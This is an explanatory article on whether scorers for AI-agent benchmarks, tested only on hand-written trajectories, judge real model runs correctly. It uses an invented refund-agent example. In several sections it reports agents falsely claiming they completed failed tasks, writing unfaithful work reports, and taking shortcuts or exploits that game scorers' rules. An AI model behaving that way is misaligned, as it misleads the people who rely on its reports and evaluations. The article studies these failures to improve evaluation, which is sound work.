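# Do scorers tested only on hand-written examples work on trajectories produced by AI agents?

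## What is a scorer, and why is it first tested on hand-written trajectories?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as search a database, edit files or issue a payment. A benchmark for agents is a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the results. In each task, the agent receives an instruction and an environment to work in, such as a copy of a shop's order system or a computer with a broken program on it. Researchers and companies compare agents by their scores, and some developers also use the scores to train new models, so a marking error can affect both the comparisons and the new models.

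A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. It includes the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the end state, meaning how the agent left the environment. An agent's account of what it did can be wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent may say it has booked a flight, but only the reservations database shows whether the booking exists.

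A scorer turns a trajectory, or just its end state, into a verdict, usually pass or fail. It may be a program, a set of rules or a second language model. Papers also call it a grader, a verifier or a checker. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent runs from many benchmarks, distinguishes the verifier, which performs a check, from the scoring rule, which combines the results of one or more verifiers into a single score of 0 or 1.

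The trajectories given to a scorer are either model runs or fixtures. A model run is a trajectory produced by an AI agent attempting the task, and the first set of model runs on a new benchmark is its baseline. A fixture is a trajectory that the benchmark's creators wrote or edited by hand, and they know its correct verdict in advance.

### A refund agent and four fixtures

Suppose a shop gives an agent four tools, which look up an order, check whether it is eligible for a refund, pay the refund, and send the customer a reply. A customer wants to return a $40 kettle. The shop's policy allows the return but deducts a $6 restocking fee, so the right refund is $34. The policy also requires the eligibility check before any payment. The payment tool doesn't enforce the policy and will pay any amount on any order.

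The scorer has two rules. The first searches the trajectory for an eligibility check on this order before the payment. The second checks that the shop's database ends with exactly one refund on the order, for $34. A trajectory passes if it satisfies both rules and fails otherwise. No agent has tried the task yet, so the benchmark's developers write four trajectories by hand and run the scorer on them.

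| Fixture | Steps | Refund in the database | Correct verdict | Scorer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | look up, check, pay $34, reply | $34 | pass | pass |
| Skipped check | look up, pay $34, reply | $34 | fail | fail |
| Wrong amount | look up, check, pay $40, reply | $40 | fail | fail |
| Empty run | none | none | fail | fail |

The scorer gets all four right. The correct refund is the reference solution, a known correct way of doing the task, which the scorer must accept. The skipped check and the wrong amount each differ from it in one place. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong trajectory like this a near-miss. The empty run checks that the scorer doesn't pass an agent that does nothing.

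This example is invented, but it closely resembles a published one. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where the refund tool pays out even if the agent hasn't checked the order's eligibility, as a real payments interface would. In that environment, only a strict rule checker can tell whether the agent made the check before issuing a refund.

### What different scorers read

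Many scorers check only the end state. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, compares the database after the conversation with the one that known correct changes would produce. It also checks the agent's replies for any facts the customer needed. In one of its retail tasks, the agent passes if its only change to the database is the right return, on the right order and payment card, and its replies contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The result does not depend on which records the agent looked up or in what order. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that scorers are designed this way because many trajectories may be correct, as long as they end in the target state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies the same method to 507 business workflows, where an ineligible refund shows up as a difference from the expected database. For 30 of those workflows,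 it adds a written requirement on the final reply, because a database cannot show what the agent told the customer.

The drawback is that such a scorer ignores the steps the agent took. In the kettle task, the correct run and the run that skips the check leave identical databases, so an end-state check alone would pass both. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) measured how often this happens in practice. It applied an automatic procedure checker to 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned full marks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The checker found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them. Some of the breaches were mild, such as adding two prices in the reply when the rules called for the calculator tool. τ²-bench mostly isn't meant to measure procedure, so the full marks were not necessarily mistakes.

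The simplest scorers match strings or answers. Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has one built-in scorer that looks for the target anywhere in the model's output and another that looks for it in a fixed position (UK AISI, *Standard Scorers*). A good matcher accepts answers that differ from the target only in form and rejects those that differ in substance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran a fixture test on the matcher that ships with GAIA, a benchmark of questions with short factual answers. They gave it prepared submissions for five types of answer. It accepted all five correct ones and all five that differed only in spacing, capitals or units, and it rejected all five plausible fabrications. The same survey covered nine benchmarks and found one whose scorer graded only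 the format of a submission and the agent's own report about it.

For programming tasks, the scorer is usually a test suite run on the agent's final code. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), a submission passes only if the project builds and every hidden test succeeds, and a crash or timeout counts as a failure. Regrading all 1,210 submissions gave the same verdicts, which is evidence that the scorer is consistent but doesn't establish that its verdicts are correct.

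Other scorers apply rules to the transcript itself. *MANTRA* (2026) generates such checks from a company's written policy. A check can require or forbid a particular tool call with particular arguments, or require one call to come before another, as the first rule in the kettle task does.

When a rule can't do the scoring, authors use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to act as the scorer. The material given to the judge varies widely. In *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a personal computer, the judge receives every action and screenshot, and it runs once for each of the task's criteria. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), the judge receives the agent's output and a log of the changes the agent made, but not the trajectory. With only that material, a judge in the kettle task would have little basis for distinguishing the trajectory that skipped the check from the correct refund,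 because both made the same change.

Benchmarks often combine several of these methods. Anthropic sketches a scorer for a refund task that checks the final status of the ticket and the refund. The scorer also requires an identity check and a payment of no more than $100, limits the conversation to ten turns, and uses an LLM to judge whether the agent showed empathy.

### Why authors begin with fixtures

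A scorer takes a trajectory as input and works the same way whoever produced that trajectory. In *How to write a sample-dependent scorer*, a tutorial from the software vendor LatticeFlow, a scorer processes 17 recorded conversations in under a minute without calling a model. It is therefore easy to test a scorer before any agent has attempted the benchmark, and at that stage hand-written trajectories are often the only ones available. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, whose system writes scorers automatically, explain that a programmer can check code by running tests on it, but the author of a scorer has nothing to run it on because the attempts it will judge, and their labels, do not exist yet.

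The usual first step is a reference solution. Anthropic recommends one for every task because it shows both that the task is solvable and that the scorer accepts a right answer. Inspect Evals is a shared library of benchmarks built on Inspect. Its *Best Practices for Evaluations* asks for a simple "gold solver" that produces the right answer, so that authors can test the scoring logic. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to use mock model outputs in their tests, which keeps the results the same from run to run. The guide also expects baseline results from at least one frontier model, so mock tests alone do not satisfy it.

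Benchmark papers report the results of these checks as evidence of quality. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which builds tasks from building-sensor records, states that all 89 of its canonical test trajectories pass its scorer. *APEX-Agents* reports that its judge graded every criterion correctly on 480 reference answers prepared in advance. Both sets contain only correct work, so neither check could have exposed a scorer that also passes incorrect work.

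Testing on fixtures also saves labelling work. In the APEX-Agents baseline, eight agents attempted each of 480 tasks eight times, producing 30,720 trajectories. Measuring how often a scorer was right on that many trajectories requires labelling a large share of them by hand. Fixtures don't need this step because their labels are known when they are made. Mohammadi started from correct trajectories produced by a fixed script, changed one step at a time, and replayed the altered sequence of calls in a fresh copy of the environment so that the tool results were real. This technique, called fault injection, produced 300 faulty trajectories in which the type and position of the fault were known exactly without hand labelling.

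Another argument for fixtures would hold even if model runs were free. Real logs mix the scorer's errors with tool failures, logging gaps and prompt quirks. *ContractEval* (2026) gives this as its reason for testing scorers on audited trajectories with one planted fault each. If the scorer misses the fault, it is clear exactly what it missed.

Finally, some behaviour is too rare to collect easily. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, reviewed all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard and set eight scores to zero because the agents had exploited a loophole or broken the rules. At that rate of one run in 364, a benchmark author who wanted ten real examples to test a scorer on would need more than 3,600 runs, and would have to find the examples without a tested scorer. The author could instead write ten examples by hand without running any agents.

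### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A scorer makes a false rejection when it fails a run in which the agent did the task correctly, and a false acceptance when it passes a run in which the agent did not do the task or broke its rules.

| | The run was correct | The run was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes it | correct pass | false acceptance |
| Scorer fails it | false rejection | correct fail |

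These names avoid confusion, because papers use "false positive" for opposite errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a faulty run that passes. Mohammadi, whose judges look for faults, uses it for a correct run that the judge flags.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) documents a false rejection in τ²-bench. A customer asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the others. The agent cancelled the right two and reported $708, the sum of the remaining reservations' costs, $402 and $306. The scorer failed the run because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that wrongly included the reservations the customer wanted to cancel. In the kettle task, a scorer that looked only at the end state and passed the run despite the skipped check would make the opposite error, a false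 acceptance.

Three rates summarise a scorer's record:

- Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs that the scorer fails: correct fails ÷ (correct fails + false acceptances).
- Specificity is the share of correct runs that it passes: correct passes ÷ (correct passes + false rejections).
- Precision is the share of its fail verdicts that are deserved: correct fails ÷ (correct fails + false rejections).

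Unlike the other two, precision depends on how common faults are. One of Mohammadi's LLM judges caught 86% of the faulty trajectories and rejected none of the 100 correct ones. With only 100 correct trajectories, the true rate of false rejection could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, precision would be about 0.99 in the test set, where three in four trajectories were faulty. If only 5% were faulty, as might be the case for an agent in real use, precision would fall to 0.55, meaning nearly half of the trajectories the judge rejected would be correct.

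On its four fixtures, the refund scorer has a sensitivity of 3 out of 3, a specificity of 1 out of 1 and a precision of 3 out of 3. Its specificity was measured on only one correct trajectory, written by the people who wrote the rules.

Even benchmarks checked far more carefully than the refund benchmark have had defects. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, has a reference solution for each task, and before release the tasks went through human review and attempts to cheat the tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later found that 28 of the tasks needed repair. The most common defect was a mismatch between what the instruction asked for and what the tests checked, and others included outdated software packages and tight memory or time limits. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, argues that a judge should be measured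 on the trajectories it will actually face, and it does this using human labels on runs from many different agents. The refund benchmark's scorer has only been shown to give correct verdicts on four hand-written trajectories, which is little evidence of how it will do on the next thousand model runs.

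## How do model runs differ from trajectories that people write?

The refund benchmark's four fixtures are short and tidy. The longest has four steps, none contains more than one mistake, and when two of them use the same tools, they use them in the same order. Model runs are often much messier. This affects a scorer only if one of its rules depends on tidiness, but such a rule is easy to miss when every test trajectory is tidy.

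### The route

Suppose the customer gives the order number, and the eligibility check also returns the price. An agent can skip the look-up, check eligibility, pay $34 and reply. The refund scorer passes this run because neither of its rules requires the look-up. A scorer that compares runs with the reference solution might fail it. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, includes such a checker. Its strict mode requires the run's tool names to match the expected list exactly. Its relaxed mode allows extra calls but still requires every expected tool, in the expected order. If the expected list is the reference solution, the run without the look-up fails in both modes, even though its route is also correct.

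Human annotators for *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found 54 plans that were correct but differed from the reference. A judge built on Gemini 3 Pro, told to check whether a plan would work and not whether it resembled the reference, agreed with the annotators on 92.6% of them. For programming tasks, *AgentLens* (2026) instead merges several successful runs into one graph of known good routes and treats equivalent search commands as the same step.

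Agents also repeat calls or make them in an unexpected order. In the kettle task, an agent might look up the order, check eligibility, look the order up again to confirm the price, and then pay the refund. This run is acceptable, but strict matching would fail it, and so would a no-repeat rule that covered the look-up tool. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training tool-using agents, notes that agents can make independent read-only calls in any order. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) ignores order and compares successful runs by the set of tools they used, because requiring a sequence added noise without making the measure more sensitive. The refund scorer must still confirm that the eligibility check came before the payment, because the policy requires it, but the rest of the order in the reference solution is only how the developers happened to write it.

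Agents also sometimes correct their own mistakes. For example, an agent might subtract $10 instead of $6, refund $30, notice the error and refund another $4. The customer has the correct $34, but the database now holds two refunds, and the scorer would fail the run because it allows exactly one.

Agents often make mistakes in runs that succeed, at least when they answer questions by searching the web. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 2,790 runs by such agents. Of the successful runs, 36.9% contained at least one harmful error, such as treating an unsupported claim as settled. The annotators didn't count failed searches, or mistakes the agent recovered from, as errors in themselves, so the share of successful runs with any kind of mistake or failed step is probably higher.

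Model runs are also longer than hand-written ones. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 failed runs by the model GLM-4.6. The median customer-service run, from τ²-bench, had 14 events. The median run from SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, had 35, and the longest had 250. In a long refund conversation, the customer might ask about a toaster and a missing parcel before asking about the kettle. A rule that accepted any eligibility check before any payment would give the right verdict on all the short fixtures that test it. However, it would wrongly accept a long run in which the agent checked the toaster's eligibility and refunded the kettle. The refund scorer avoids this because its rule specifies which order is involved, but *AgentTrustCI*'s sequence check compares only tool names. Length also makes an LLM judge's task harder, because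 the judge must find the one relevant line among hundreds.

### The result

Real failures often contain a lot of correct work. Suppose a customer returns a kettle and a toaster, and the agent refunds the kettle correctly but forgets the toaster. A scorer that checks only the first order would pass this run. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on geographic data, agents carried out 68–83% of the required operations but solved only 12–33% of the tasks. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), whose tasks span several devices, agents sometimes declared a task complete but failed the final check. In 40.9–58.0% of those runs, depending on the agent, the file, record or device state existed but its contents were wrong. A scorer that checks only whether a refund record exists would miss that kind of failure.

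Faults also come in groups. An agent might skip the eligibility check, forget the fee and then tell the customer that no fee applies. Yang and colleagues' failed runs contained 3.9 linked errors on average, with 2.0 in the customer-service runs and 6.2 in the web-research runs. These figures are approximate, because AI annotators produced the counts and the set includes only runs on which they agreed. Extra faults usually make it easier for a pass/fail scorer to fail a run, since it has to detect only one. But faults can also cancel each other out. An agent that misreads the kettle's price as $34 and then forgets the fee pays the right amount, and the refund scorer passes it. A fixture with one planted fault can't reveal this problem, because it has no second fault to cancel the first.

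A scorer can fail a run over rounding or formatting even when the agent's reasoning is sound. If an item costs $39.99 and the refund fee is 15%, the fee comes to $5.9985. An agent that rounds the fee to $6.00 refunds $33.99, while one that drops the fraction of a cent refunds $34.00. If the policy doesn't specify rounding, a scorer that accepts only the developers' own figure will fail one of them. Exact matching can also reject a correct reply because of its format, since "$34", "34.00 USD" and "thirty-four dollars" all mean the same thing. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) saw no marking errors from exact matching in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, but they had trained their models on the exact answer format. An agent attempting a new benchmark usually hasn't had that training.

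### The ending

In the refund fixtures, everything the agent tells the customer is true. In a model run, the payment tool might time out, leaving no refund in the database, and the agent might still reply that $34 is on its way. The refund scorer marks this run as failed because it checks the database. A judge that reads only the conversation has to assume the reply is accurate.

Agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used text patterns to search 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench for closing messages that claimed success. It found them in 45% of failed runs on the airline tasks and 48% on the retail tasks, but only 3% on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. *RUIBench* (2026) found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts at controlling a robot ended in a claim of completion,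 as did 70.9% of Codex's. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), an agent failed 45 command-line tasks and wrote a final report on 35 of them. In all 35 reports, it said it had verified every requirement.

Authors sometimes plant false reports in trajectories on purpose. In one *HINTBench* (2026) trajectory, the mail server returns an error, but the agent reports that it sent the email. False reports in real runs can be much less obvious. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the largest group of overstated claims concerned partly finished work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place. Nearly everything in the log of such a run supports the report.

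Other runs have no proper ending. A refund agent might pay the $34 and then hit its turn limit before replying. The refund scorer passes this run even though the customer hears nothing, because neither rule checks the reply. A scorer that treats the last log entry as the agent's answer would read a payment receipt instead. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robotics benchmark, separates missing reports from wrong ones because when a budget limit cuts off a run, we can't tell what the agent would have concluded. Agents can also finish the job and fail to stop. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 simulated household episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the environment.

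Agents can also take deliberate shortcuts that satisfy a scorer's rule without doing what the rule is meant to test. A refund agent could send the eligibility check and the payment together, without waiting for the result of the check. The log shows a check before a payment, which satisfies the scorer's first rule, but the agent had decided to pay whatever the result. The rule works only if agents that make the check also use its result. *TIER* (2026) describes a similar effect in training. When correct answers earned too small a share of the reward, the model learned to produce valid, well-formed tool calls without getting the answers right. Agents have also found shortcuts in published benchmarks, which are relevant to false acceptance in particular.

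### Three gaps between fixtures and runs

No refund fixture contains a repeated call, a corrected payment or a false report, so the fixture test doesn't show how the scorer grades runs that do. An author who thinks of one of these cases can write a fixture for it in a few minutes.

The fixtures may also contain the right kinds of run in the wrong proportions. Authors usually choose the proportions themselves. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) uses one handwritten example for each variant of a scenario and more generated by GPT-4o, aiming for an even balance among four variants. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of generated trajectories for testing safety judges, contains 503 safe trajectories and 497 unsafe ones. An even balance helps compare a scorer's accuracy on different kinds of run, but it isn't an estimate of how often each kind occurs.

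The proportions of different kinds of failure can change a scorer's overall accuracy a great deal. A scorer might catch only half of the failed runs that contain a false claim of success, but all other failed runs. In Advani's data, 13% of GPT-5.2's failed runs and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's contained such a claim, so the scorer would catch 93.5% of GPT-5.2's failures and 60.5% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. No single mix of fixtures could have predicted both figures. A comparison of the two models would also favour Qwen3-Max-Thinking, because the scorer would miss more of its failures.

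The third gap concerns runs whose correct verdict is unclear because the author never considered them. For example, the agent that paid $30 and then $4 gave the customer the right amount, but the shop may have good reasons to want a single payment, and the policy doesn't cover this. Or suppose an agent tries to pay before checking eligibility, the payment fails because of a network error, and the agent then makes the check and pays correctly. The agent tried to do what the rule forbids, but no money went out before the check. A scorer will return a verdict on both runs, but nobody can say whether it is right until the author decides what the policy means.

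Hand-written fixtures tend to hide this gap, because the people who write them choose the verdict first and write the trajectory to fit. When five reviewers checked all 1,000 *ATBench* trajectories, they changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels. But on 50 unsafe trajectories, independent annotators agreed with the final label for the type of failure only 67.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues took 150 runs that were known failures and hid the outcomes from their AI annotators, who judged that some of the runs contained no clear error. A scorer that reads only the log faces the same difficulty.

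### Attempts to measure realism

Li and colleagues had three graduate students in agent safety rate the realism of samples from *ATBench*, with 50 ratings each, on a scale from 1 (clearly unrealistic) to 5 (realistic). The average was 4.09. The users' requests scored lowest, at 4.02, probably because a language model playing the user tends to put all the background into one message, while real users write shorter messages (such as "hi, can I return something?") and add details later.

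The rating shows that the trajectories are individually plausible, but it can't establish that the collection has the same mix of behaviour as real runs. The raters scored no real runs for comparison. Li and colleagues themselves warn against treating the trajectories as equivalent to those of deployed agents.

Wu and colleagues tested whether artificial errors could stand in for a model's own. Their study concerns training, not scoring. They trained three small language models on worked solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems. They planted errors in a fifth of the solutions and followed each error with a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. They hoped the models would learn to catch their own errors.

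The planted errors were realistic by one strict measure. For each model, the researchers collected 100 multiplication solutions containing the model's own errors and compared each with 10,000 artificial errors. Between 95.3% and 99.0% of the models' errors exactly matched an artificial one. Yet the training did little for self-correction. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of errors that a model had made naturally. Accuracy on multiplication barely improved, although two of the three models gained about 10 points on Sudoku.

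The likely explanation is that a model's errors depend on what came before them, while the planted ones were placed at random. The result doesn't carry over directly to a rule-based scorer, which isn't trained on its fixtures. A rule that compares $40 with $34 works the same way whether a person or a model made the mistake. The result is more relevant to a judge trained on artificial faults, though the evidence there is mixed. Li and colleagues trained a small judge on 2,000 generated trajectories, and its accuracy on a separate benchmark of real agent records rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. Wu and colleagues do show that a list of planted errors can match nearly all the real ones and still be a poor substitute for them.

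### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A more direct measurement is to train a classifier to distinguish fixtures from model runs. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses this method, called a classifier two-sample test, on computer logs. For the refund benchmark it would work like this:

1. Collect many fixtures and many model runs on the same tasks, and label each with its origin.
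2. Describe each trajectory by features such as its length, the order of its tool calls, the number of retries and the wording of the reply.
3. Train the classifier on some of the trajectories, and have it give each of the others a score, *h*, that is higher the more the trajectory looks like a model run.
4. Calculate the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model run scores higher than a randomly chosen fixture:

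AUC = Pr(*h*(run) > *h*(fixture))

An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates the two groups perfectly. The test needs model runs, so an author can't use it before the baseline exists. It also needs far more than four fixtures. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports an inconclusive result from a small sample. An LLM judge tried to tell 30 real course reviews from 30 artificial ones and was right 43.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 31.6% to 55.9%, included chance but was too wide to conclude that the two kinds were equivalent.

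Accuracy well below chance can also be a sign of a difference. *TRACER* (2026) gave a judge pairs of real and synthetic τ²-bench trajectories and asked which one a human had written. The judge chose the synthetic one in 57.0% of retail pairs and 68.9% of telecom pairs. If the two kinds were indistinguishable, both figures should be close to 50%. Especially in the telecom pairs, the judge seems to have detected a difference but used it to pick the wrong trajectory.

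A detectable difference may not affect the scorer's verdicts. Suppose every refund fixture uses an order number beginning with 99, and no model run does. The classifier would reach an AUC of 1 from that alone, but the refund scorer wouldn't be affected, because it reads only the position of the eligibility check and the refunds in the database. Its accuracy depends on how those two things relate to the correct verdict, and that relationship could be the same in both groups. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, found something similar when they altered a set of tasks by masking words and having a language model fill the gaps. The more words they masked, the more the pattern of tool calls differed from the original, but the ranking of the three models they tested stayed largely the same. Training the classifier only on the parts of the trajectory that the scorer reads is therefore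 more informative.

A low AUC isn't proof of safety either. If a share *e* of model runs are of a kind missing from the fixtures, and the rest are indistinguishable from the fixtures, even a perfect classifier reaches an AUC of only 0.5 + *e*/2. For the exploits and broken rules in OWE-Bench, which occur in one run in 364, the AUC would be about 0.501. No practical test would detect a difference that small, even though a scorer is most likely to be wrong on those runs.

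## What does a perfect result on fixtures prove?

The refund scorer gave the correct verdict on all four of its fixtures. A single wrong verdict, such as passing the $40 refund, would have disproved the claim that the scorer is always right. Four correct verdicts, or even four hundred, can't prove that claim. They are still evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how the developers chose the fixtures and what they want to conclude.

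### A failed fixture

Zhang and colleagues, who tested GAIA's answer matcher, used three prepared submissions to find a serious fault in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent downloads trade records page by page from a simulated data service, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the cleaned records with a description of them and a log of its work. The scorer awards up to 100 points under six headings. For correctness, worth 30 points, it compares the number of records submitted with the number the agent declared, but never compares the records themselves with the true ones.

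The team prepared the submissions for a task with 2,345 records and gave all three the same log. They calculated each submission's F1, which is 1 if the submission contains exactly the true records and 0 if it contains none of them.

| Submission | Shipped scorer's mark | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| No records | 0.648 | 0 |

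In a second test, correct records with a false description lost 0.398 of a mark, while invented records with a consistent description lost nothing.

This scorer can't distinguish invented records from correct ones, which can be shown without running any models. The fault later appeared in model runs too. When agents had to do the whole job themselves, Llama-3.3-70B scored zero against the true records in all five of its runs on one task, but the shipped scorer gave it an average of 0.523. The fault also affected a preregistered experiment on whether steadily rising difficulty harms agents more than constant difficulty. GPT-5's results supported the hypothesis under the shipped scorer, but the effect disappeared when the team scored the same runs against the true records.

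However, a failed fixture doesn't show how often the fault matters. In ComtradeBench's original setup, fixed code downloaded, cleaned and submitted the records for the agent. Seven models tested this way on one task all submitted identical, correct records. The scorer would have accepted invented records, but none of these runs contained any.

This kind of test is cheap if the scorer can run on a prepared submission alone. Zhang and colleagues checked whether that was possible for nine benchmarks:

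| Can the scorer run on prepared submissions without a model? | Benchmarks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | ComtradeBench, τ-bench, GAIA, BFCL (function calls) | The scorer needs only the submission or the recorded run |
| Partly | SWE-bench, WebArena (websites), OSWorld (desktop computers), AgentBench (mixed environments) | The marking code runs alone, but producing an end state for it to mark needs a live environment |
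| No | ToolBench (calls to online services) | Every verdict comes from a language model |

They ran the scorers of the four benchmarks in the first row and classified the other five by reading the source code. A "no" doesn't rule out fixtures, since an author can also give prepared trajectories to an LLM judge and pay for the model calls.

On τ-bench, the team replayed a successful run, which passed. When they corrupted one database change, it failed. They also tried an empty run on each of the 115 retail tasks. It passed five, because their correct outcome involves no database change and no required answer. An author who tried the empty run on only one task would probably have missed this.

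In a larger test of this kind, Ghafouri (2026, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*) examined the grader of MedAgentBench, where agents look up test results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri collected 193 correct trajectories, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts, and made 416 copies with one planted fault each. The benchmark's own grader, a stricter rule-based checker, and six LLM judges that could read the full trajectory then scored the copies. The table shows the share of faulty copies each scorer caught, for three of the eight kinds of fault and for all eight together.

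| Planted fault | Copies | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of the six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All eight kinds | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 trajectories in which the agent placed an order without first looking up the laboratory result that should justify it. It checks answers and orders but not look-ups, so it would accept every such trajectory, however many were tested. Agents also skip look-ups in ordinary runs, though rarely. The rule-based checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 unaltered agent runs that the grader passed. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but never retrieved the result it needed to make that decision.

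A failed fixture shows that the scorer is wrong only if the fixture's label is right. Labels are easiest to check when a program made the faulty trajectory by applying a fixed change to a correct one. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) points out that another program can then repeat the change and compare the results, whereas a person has to read a fixture that a language model wrote freely. The comparison confirms only that the change was made, not that it introduced a fault. If the change swapped two independent look-ups, for example, the trajectory would still be correct and the scorer would be right to pass it.

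The reference solution is an especially useful fixture when a language model has written the scorer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a test suite that a model wrote for a small programming problem about splitting up groups of parentheses. The problem doesn't mention malformed input, but the model's tests required an error message for it, and the problem's own correct solution failed them. Model-written tests may often reject correct solutions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30–56% of the suites accepted the correct human implementation. Running the reference solution would have caught the other suites before any agent attempted the task.

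### From a perfect result to an error rate

If Ghafouri had left out the skipped laboratory checks, the grader would have caught all 378 remaining faults. That result would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the grader works, even though it would still have accepted every skipped check.

A scorer's error rate on model runs is an average over the different kinds of run, weighted by how common each kind is:

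*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … = Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the share of model runs of kind *k*, and *e*ₖ is the scorer's error rate on that kind. The shares add up to 1. Fixtures provide evidence about *e*ₖ only for the kinds they cover, and no evidence about the shares.

MedAgentBench's grader missed every skipped check in the study and caught all the faults of the other seven kinds, so the share of faulty runs it misses equals the share that are skipped checks. In Ghafouri's set that was 38 out of 416, or 9%. If half of an agent's faulty runs were skipped checks and the rest were faults of the other seven kinds, the grader would miss 50%. The 91% in the table therefore depends as much on Ghafouri's mixture of faults as on the grader.

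A scorer can get a perfect score on its fixtures and still have a substantial error rate. Suppose it judges all 40 of a benchmark's hand-written fixtures correctly. If the fixtures were random draws from model runs, and the scorer's true error rate were *p*, the chance of a perfect score would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 7.2%. A scorer with a higher error rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 7%. (Dividing 3 by the 40 fixtures gives nearly the same answer, 7.5%.) For the refund scorer's four fixtures, the bound would be 53%.

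But hand-written fixtures aren't random draws from model runs. Suppose 30% of model runs are of kinds that no fixture covers, and be generous by treating the 40 fixtures as random draws from the other 70%. The scorer could be wrong on every uncovered run, so the bound becomes:

0.7 × 7.2% + 0.3 × 100% ≈ 35%

This is a worst case, and the real error rate could be close to zero, but the fixture test can't show where in that range it lies. Writing more fixtures of the same kinds hardly helps, because even 400 of them without an error would lower the bound only to 30.5%. The fixture writers also can't know that the uncovered share is 30% until they have looked at some model runs.

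Treating the fixtures as random draws from the covered kinds often overstates the evidence too. An author could turn the wrong-amount fixture into forty by changing the refund to $41, $42 and so on. The refund scorer compares each amount with $34 in the same way, so the forty fixtures would provide little more evidence than one.

Precision falls when faults are rare, as it did for Mohammadi's judge, and the failure rate that the benchmark reports can become misleading too. Take a scorer with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. It would get 40 randomly drawn fixtures all right about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰), so a perfect result doesn't rule it out. Here is what it would do with 1,000 model runs:

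| | Half the runs are faulty | 2% of the runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 500 | 20 |
| Faulty runs that the scorer fails | 475 | 19 |
| Correct runs that the scorer fails | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 475 ÷ 500 = 95% | 19 ÷ 68 ≈ 28% |
| Failure rate the benchmark reports | 50% | 6.8% |

The scorer makes 50 mistakes in each column. When half the runs are faulty, the false acceptances and false rejections cancel out, so the benchmark reports the correct failure rate. When only 2% are faulty, it reports more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the runs it marks as failures are correct. This is a particular problem for benchmarks that measure rare misbehaviour.

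### When one author writes both

A scorer is more likely to mishandle the kinds of run that its fixtures don't cover, because the same person usually wrote both the scorer and the fixtures. If that person didn't think of a case, they wrote neither a rule for it nor a fixture to test it.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen when an AI agent writes both a program and its tests. The agent may misunderstand the specification, in which case the program and the tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. Or it may understand the specification but test only part of it.

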